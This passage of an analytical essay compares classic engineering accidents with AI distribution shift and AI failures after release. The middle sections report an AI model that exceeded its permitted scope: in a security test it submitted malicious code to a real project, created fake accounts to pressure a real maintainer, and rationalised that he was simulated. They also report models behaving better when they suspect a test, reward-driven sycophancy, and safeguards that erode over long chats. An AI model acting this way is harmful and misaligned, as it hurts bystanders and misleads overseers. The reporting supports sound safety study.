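An old record can therefore provide some evidence about new conditions, but the evidence is much weaker and depends on the belief that the new conditions are no worse. Further winter driving adds less and less. On Ariane 5, someone would have had to put a number on the belief that the new trajectory was no harder on the guidance units than the old one. That belief would have been difficult to defend for a rocket whose horizontal velocity built up five times faster, but engineers who had already dismissed the difference might have written down a high number anyway.

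Operators can also ask for less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Those tests cannot support a claim about that many flights, but a new aircraft type initially needs only enough confidence for its first six months with a small fleet. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six, with more aircraft. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops a similar argument for autonomous vehicles.

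A failure-free record justifies confidence in long future service only if the assessor has some other reason to trust the software. If the assessor starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows that 1,000 failure-free flights justify 95 percent confidence in only about the next 53. If inspection of the design also justifies 90 percent confidence that the software has no faults, the chance of flying without a software failure stays above 90 percent however long the service lasts. But this reasoning assumes that operating conditions stay roughly the same. A fleet that moves to a new kind of route may have to begin again with a small number of flights.

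### What a proof covers

Formal proof avoids the sampling problem because it can cover every input that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. Testing the horizontal bias at 10,000 values gives little evidence about the next value up, but a short proof can show that a conversion is safe for every value from −32,768 to 32,767.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted this advantage but raised two problems. The first is that people and proof software make mistakes, although better techniques can reduce them. The second, more fundamental problem is that the real environment may differ from the one a proof assumes. Le Lann's remedy for Ariane 5 had the same weakness. Johnson and Butler added in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is feasible only if engineers design the system with it in mind.

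An assessor can account for the doubtful assumption by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If a rocket stays within the assumed range of velocities on 999 flights out of 1,000, the upper bound on its probability of failure cannot be lower than one in 1,000, however careful the proof. If the assumption had been that Ariane 5 would stay within Ariane 4's velocities, the bound would have been 1, because Ariane 5's normal trajectory exceeded them.

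### Limiting what a failure can do

Designers can also arrange the rest of the system so that the software does not need to be ultra-reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, its designers had to add a separate safety mechanism.

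Some self-driving cars have a software version of this, in which one part proposes a manoeuvre, a second checks it, and a third brings the car to a safer state if the manoeuvre fails the check. The checker's reliability is therefore crucial. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a checker can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. They found that if the logs show only that it failed, but not how, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

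A design that relies on a physical limit needs less evidence from failure-free operation. If a mechanical stop prevents a control surface from moving more than half a degree, the software can fail on every flight without moving it further. The designer can then set the untested condition's failure probability to 1 in the sum over conditions and check whether the result is tolerable. But the limit has to apply to the total effect. MCAS had a limit on each movement of the stabilizer, but it could move the stabilizer repeatedly.

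The limit also has to be one that somebody built, rather than one inferred from normal use. The horizontal bias had stayed low on Ariane 4 only because of that rocket's trajectory, and nothing in the guidance unit would keep it low on another rocket.

Such limits work best when the danger is that a component does too much, as with Knight's router. They help less when the system needs the component to keep working. A stop on Ariane 5's nozzles could have restrained the false steering command, but the rocket would still have had no working unit to measure which way it was pointing.

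## Experiments on AI models tested in one setting and used in another

A system's failure-free record does not show how often it will fail in conditions the tests left out. Researchers can often measure this for AI models, because they can run the same model thousands of times in both a familiar setting and a changed one.

### Distribution shift

Suppose a nature reserve trains an image model to tell deer from foxes. Its automatic cameras have photographed most of the deer in a meadow and most of the foxes beside a road. The rangers hold back 1,000 of these photos as a test, and the model labels 97 percent of them correctly. When they move the cameras to another valley, where foxes hunt in the meadow, the model labels most of those foxes as deer. It has learned to identify deer by the grass around them, which worked for nearly all the original photos.

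Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations in which developers train or test a model and those in which people use it. For language models, the difference is often in how people use them. For example, a test might give the model a complete question, while a user might leave out part of it.

### One task spread over several messages

Developers mostly test language models by giving them a whole task in one message, but users often begin with a vague request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this difference. The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing tests, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into parts. A second AI model played the user and revealed at most one part per message. The researchers tested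 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. His total grows by 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the melting may not be mentioned until the fifth. A model that has already answered "three hours" then has to discard that answer and start again.

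On average, the models scored 39 percent lower when the task arrived in pieces. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 out of 100 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

The models also became less consistent. Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). The good runs got only about 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A developer therefore learns rather little from seeing a conversation succeed once. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer.

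Simple remedies had limited effect. Warning the model that details might arrive gradually improved scores by about 1 percent. Repeating all the earlier details in every message recovered 15 to 20 percent of the loss. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum made them much steadier on single messages, but in conversation a gap of about 30 points remained between good and bad runs.

The simulated user is the experiment's main weakness. It always supplied every detail in the end and never got confused or gave up, so real conversations might go worse. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit for its best answer at any point. On the other hand, few people reveal one fact at a time. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause a large drop, but the researchers tested this with only 31 unusually complicated instructions and two models. In the 2026 conference version,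 Laban and colleagues describe the work as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop was 33 percent, down from 39 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these newer models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming tasks.

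In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on 627 of the split instructions. Depending on the model, the average score fell by 13.7 to 22.4 points out of 100. GPT-4.1's average loss in the original experiment works out at about 27 points, so the smaller losses here also suggest some improvement. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues scored only the final answer and ran the models at minimum randomness.

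They also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were misleading them, by replaying conversations with the same user messages but with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points, so the earlier replies account for a small part of the loss overall. They mattered more in some conversations. Replacing a single reply improved the result in 64 percent of 237 conversations that had gone badly. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers picked conversations that had failed and tried about six replacements in each, so some results could have improved by chance.

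Training can reduce the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, taught small open models to answer a piecemeal request as they would the complete one, and the models then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. This counts against the view in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that developers need to add a separate component to work out what the user means. It doesn't show that the same training would work on the largest models or with real users. (Released chatbots have also had trouble in long conversations.)

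### Medical advice with a person in between

A real user can change the outcome much more than a simulated one. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

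When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

Participants often left out details the model needed, and when the model did suggest the right condition, they often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Neither standard medical exams nor simulated patients predicted these failures. Simulated patients written by researchers depend on assumptions about how people behave. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had a similar weakness, because the pilots in them knew more about the fault than an airline crew would.

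The participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have, which may have made them less careful. The three models are also old now. Newer ones may ask better questions, but these results can't show how much that would help.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, reports that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question in a thread to 59.0 on the second follow-up, while the older GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank by about half. Some of the drop could reflect harder follow-up questions, since a patient's later questions differ from the first. No patient had to act on the answers, so the test leaves out the step where Bean's participants went wrong.

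### The July 2026 incident

A model can also give a correct answer about an action and then act against that answer. The best evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring how well AI models could break into computer systems. One of the models, Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off.

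In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The model had described the maintainer in its written reasoning as a simulated character in the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

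If the model had only been misled about who was real, better information should have stopped it. AISI tested this by replaying the incident offline.

### What changed in the replays

During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They tested nine levels with 25 runs each, for 225 runs per model, and used another program to generate realistic responses to the model's attempted actions.

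With each edited summary, the researchers let the model continue its task in some runs, and in others they stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the rules of the test.

The added facts changed Mythos 5's answers. With about four of them in place, it more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They did not change its conduct. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every one of the 25 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true share of runs in which it would have stopped is probably below 12 percent. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended in a completed one.)

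An explicit prohibition prevented most attacks, whereas information about who would be harmed had no visible effect on the attack rate. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that developers would normally put such a rule in the instructions and not in a summary, and a model might obey it more reliably there.

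Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the same mismatch. They often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said this would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

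The replays began with an attack already under way, so they tested whether a model would stop attacking, not whether it would start an attack. They still undermine a common kind of safety test, in which developers ask a model whether something is acceptable and use the answer to predict what it will do.

### Reasons that all pointed the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". All 15 bad arguments they listed from models about the maintainer supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that gives instructions to AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a fake environment, although the year was correct.

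The model made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did. If it had just been poor at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that lets the task continue. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training process. It also relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reach decisions.

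AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, to find out whether the incident was a one-off. It recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The last column gives the main reason each model wrote down for not doing so.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not doing so |
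|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

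The two zeros do not mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 did not attempt the attack mostly because it judged the attack impractical, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier, or a more capable successor might find a way to carry it out. OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did have higher rates. The 8 percent for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

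### Models that recognise a test

Opus 5.5's result of zero is harder to interpret, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. By the 3/n rule, its true rate in exercises like these is probably below 1 percent.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. AISI measured it by searching the models' reasoning for suspicions of a test and by asking them afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2 percent of runs, but when asked, it identified that purpose in 45 percent of its answers. The later Anthropic models, which attacked much less, were far more likely to suspect a test. Better training may have made them safer, or they may have attacked less because they noticed they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts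 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

A second kind of suspicion could push the results the other way, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 percent could overstate the danger. AISI still considers such behaviour important evidence, with good reason, because models also mistake real surroundings for fake ones. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its staff's ordinary use of a model.

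AISI found a correlation between suspicion and good conduct across models, which does not establish that one caused the other. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier experiment, supports a causal link. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of doing so in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. The researchers found that awareness of a test made covert rule-breaking less likely and that lack of awareness made it more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, though they could not say how much. o3 is now well over a year old, and the size of the effect may differ in current models.

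A rocket's guidance unit cannot distinguish a test bench from a launch, so making the bench more realistic always makes the test more informative. If an AI model looks for signs of a test, the test must also be realistic enough for the model to mistake it for real use. AISI could not make its replays realistic enough for GPT-6 Astra, so it left that model out of its main replay results.

### When test scores do predict

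Some of the best-known research on distribution shift is more encouraging. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photos for a standard image-recognition test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos, but the best models on the old photos were nearly always the best on the new ones.

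In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity much more widely. They tested many image models in familiar conditions and in changed ones, such as satellite pictures from later years and wildlife photos from cameras in new places. When they plotted each model's accuracy in the new conditions against its accuracy in the old ones, after rescaling both, the points lay close to a straight line. Models with different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training fell near the same line. A developer could therefore improve a model's performance in the new conditions just by improving its performance in the old ones.

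Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including some artificially distorted images and tissue samples from a hospital that had not supplied training data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models that did better in familiar conditions did worse in new ones. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models those studies had selected. The linear pattern is common, but nobody can assume it will hold for an untested change of conditions.

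Laban's conversation experiment fits the encouraging pattern better than its headline result suggests. The 13 models, out of 15, that completed all six kinds of task rank in almost the same order by average score on complete instructions as on split ones. The rank correlation is 0.95, where 1 would mean identical orders. Someone choosing between a weak model and a strong one could have relied on the ordinary test with complete instructions.

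The ordinary test was much less useful for predicting how well the chosen model would perform. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 78 on complete instructions and 47 on split ones, a drop that could not be predicted from the first score alone. Li and colleagues also found that models that did better on complete instructions did not lose less in conversation. Small leads can disappear too. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested models that look up documents before answering, Llama 3.3 beat Gemma by 5.1 points on complete questions but tied with it on split ones.

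Even where the straight line holds, someone has to test several models in the new conditions to locate it. A new model's ordinary score then gives a reasonable forecast of its score in those conditions, as long as they do not change again. The line describes accuracy, and AISI's results give no reason to expect a similar one for conduct. Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and attacked outsiders far more often, but its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in one run out of 300.

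## AI failures after release that testing had missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several failures in released systems that their tests missed, and investigators have examined a serious accident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

Some of these failures were in the model, the trained network that produces the answers. In others, the model had not changed and the fault was in the service around it, which includes the servers that run the model, the software that sends them requests, and the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. A developer can test a model thoroughly before release, but engineers keep changing the service afterwards.

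### A GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

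OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before release. Staff ran the model on questions that tested skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests mainly checked whether a malicious user could do harm with it. Experienced staff also chatted with the model to form an impression of its behaviour. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used it.

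The update generally did well on the question sets, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some experienced staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the guidelines had an entire section on it. OpenAI had therefore specified the desired behavior adequately but had not verified that the model followed it.

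Testing the update on more users would probably not have helped. The trial already took place in real conditions, but it measured whether people approved of the answers, and people often approve of flattery. A man who asks whether to leave his job and put his savings into a doubtful business may immediately give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up and not discover for a year that it was bad advice.

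Users' approval had also influenced the model's training, because the update added a reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The trial then measured the model partly by the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault that the ratings had encouraged. The Mars Climate Orbiter's engineers had a similar problem when they checked its software against calculations containing the same error.

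OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so their individual effects are unclear.

Staff monitored the release over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

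OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned to have volunteers try models and comment on them before release. Giving more weight to testers' unease is sensible, but OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how many good updates this would delay.

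### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules. Microsoft had a similar problem in early 2023, when its Bing chatbot gave hostile and bizarre replies in long conversations and the company limited their length.

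OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. It said this safeguard weakened because parts of a model's safety training could degrade over a long exchange. Separate software that was supposed to block dangerous answers also sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

The August statement gives much less detail than the account of the GPT-4o update. It does not describe earlier tests of long conversations, how often the safeguards failed, or after how many messages. OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of the weakness "over time", so outsiders cannot tell how long the problem had existed.

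Long conversations are also hard to test because they need a closed-loop test, in which a real or simulated person responds to each answer. The Patriot missile's timing error grew at a steady rate that engineers could calculate. There is no known formula for how a chatbot's safeguards change as a conversation gets longer, so testers have to try many lengths and kinds of conversation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability at over 95 percent in longer, more difficult conversations. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose both the conversations and the definition of a good response. Even a 5 percent failure rate would be serious if it applied to people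 in crisis.

OpenAI has since developed evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It has also given a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, short summaries of safety-related context. In its tests, the model's performance improved by 39 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI still describes recognising gradually emerging risks as a difficult, long-term challenge.

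### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the service. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each.

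The first fault began on 5 August, when software started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first the fault affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among the servers, and two days later the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour.

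The second fault came from a wrong setting on some of the Google chips. From 25 August, it occasionally caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code.

The third fault affected how the software chose each word. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and the software then picks from the likely ones. Two steps in the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which word was most likely, so the software sometimes dropped the most likely word before choosing. For example, if the text so far was "The capital of France is" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 98 percent, the software might drop "Paris" and answer "Lyon".

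A workaround had concealed this third fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. With this fault, the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, depending on factors such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's regular tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault also affected so few requests that it would have been hard to see in an average score. In a test of 1,000 questions routed in the same way as public requests, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had got all eight wrong, its score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. A test that used only correctly configured servers would have missed the fault, just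 as a test of Knight Capital's seven updated servers would have missed the fault on the eighth.

A fault that affects few requests can still reach many people. If each request has a 0.8 percent chance of hitting the fault, someone who sends 50 has about a one in three chance of hitting it at least once. Anthropic found that around 30 percent of people using Claude Code, its programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Their later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

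Complaints rose on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Detailed reports from users helped to isolate the faults, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began, and had installed the fix on all platforms by 18 September.

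Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and began running them continuously on the servers that the public uses. It also replaced the approximate method of choosing words with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

The software developer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). He pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the third fault printed its results without checking them automatically. The criticism is reasonable, but a unit test might still have missed this fault, which came and went depending on which other operations were running. No unit test of the word-choosing software would have found the routing fault.

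### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three product changes. Developers who connected their own software directly to Claude were unaffected, which supports Anthropic's view that the models were not at fault. The UK institute's incident of July 2026 was potentially more harmful, but it happened during a test.

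| Change | Time in use | Evidence before release | Problem in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Users preferred better results |
| Deleting old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | It passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | The software kept deleting reasoning on every later turn |
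| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing | Coding quality fell |

In testing, Anthropic had correctly predicted that the first change would slightly reduce quality, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

The second change is the clearest example of an untested condition. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. If a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to save money and time. A programming error made it keep deleting reasoning for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

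To find this error, a tester had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments made the error harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic later had its own AI models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. However, the engineers already knew which change to examine, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms such a review would raise.

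The third change was an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. The original tests showed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its own tests nor staff use reproduced the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) described weeks of user backlash. Rajesh Jethwa, an executive at a software consultancy, told LeadDev that the company's explanation was constructive but had come about seven weeks after the first change.

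Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to test every change to its instructions on each model, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. Gradual release would suit the first and third changes, which affected ordinary work. It would be less reliable for the second unless the first users to receive it included enough people who returned to old sessions.

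### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with no one inside. The robotaxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to move out of traffic after others. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

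Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the accident. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from Exponent's findings and those of a law firm, Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense of a part that stopped working as intended. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

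The published investigations do not establish how Cruise had tested this function, or whether anyone had simulated a collision that left a person under the car. Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, excluded the company's safety processes from its review.

The accident was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles, according to the software engineer Luu's notes on the law firm's report. By the 3/n rule, 5 million miles without an injury would show only that the rate was probably below one per 1.7 million miles. After the accident, Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5 and 39 percent, so road experience alone would probably not have revealed the fault.

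Simulation could have been much quicker. After the accident, Cruise took about three weeks to search its driving records and run extensive simulations of similar circumstances. Testers could have started with a person under a stopped car and checked whether the car moved, without having to predict how she got there. Predicting the exact sequence would have been difficult, and staff had called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through it an "insane hypothetical".

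Koopman proposed keeping the car still after a detected collision until remote staff can look at the scene, a precaution that requires even less foresight. Staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Stranded Cruise cars had previously blocked traffic and emergency crews, but waiting a few seconds after a collision would have added little to that problem.

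Cruise's remote staff saw and heard parts of the accident almost immediately, but its crisis team did not learn of the dragging until the early hours of the next morning. Senior executives decided that day not to ground the fleet. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company stopped all its driverless cars two days later. In November it recalled the software on all 950 affected vehicles and issued a correction that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to two years.

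Cruise later went out of business. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), from the US road safety regulator, closed the federal investigation in January 2025.

### What companies disclose and what nobody notices

Companies decide which of these failures to explain. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's 2025 statement that it did not "typically share this level of technical detail". It made an exception because of the scale and complexity of the faults. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent failures that customers had already complained about, compared with those that staff corrected quietly.

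Outsiders also have trouble checking the explanations. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, who had crash records, chatbot users see only the answers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of high demand. Its account of the faults is detailed and plausible, but nobody without access to its servers can rule out other causes.

Official investigations do not always solve this problem. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators. Exponent's published report omits some technical information. Koopman advised readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. The law also required Cruise to report the accident to the federal regulator, but its first two reports left out the dragging.

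The accounts seldom include the number of uneventful uses. OpenAI did not estimate how many conversations the GPT-4o update had made worse. Anthropic gave the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but many of those requests may still have received good answers. NHTSA's figures on Cruise are unusually informative because they include near misses. They list 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision and three in an injury, but not how many pedestrians the cars passed without conflict. The three injuries are hard to reconcile with Luu's figure of no earlier injuries in 5 million miles, unless the two counts cover different vehicles or periods.

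None of these records include harm that nobody notices. A person who finds Thai characters in an English answer will notice the error at once, but someone given flattering advice may be pleased with it, follow it and never connect the result with the chatbot.

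## Which engineering lessons transfer to AI deployment

Several faults in released AI systems resemble the older accidents, which suggest six precautions. AI developers can adopt all six to some extent, but the precautions work best where engineers don't need to understand what happens inside the model.

### Stating where a model is known to work

Ariane 5's engineers needed a one-line restriction on use that gave the range of horizontal bias the software could handle. The equivalent for an AI model is a list of the languages, tasks, tools and conversation lengths the developer has tested.

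US federal law already requires makers of medical devices to show that a device suits its "intended use", as Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The intended use also determines how strict the controls are, so they are much looser for a tongue depressor than for a brain implant. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks.

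A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and nobody can find its limits by reading its code, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. A developer can report having tested conversations of up to 50 messages, but those tests don't show whether the model starts to fail at 60 messages or 600.

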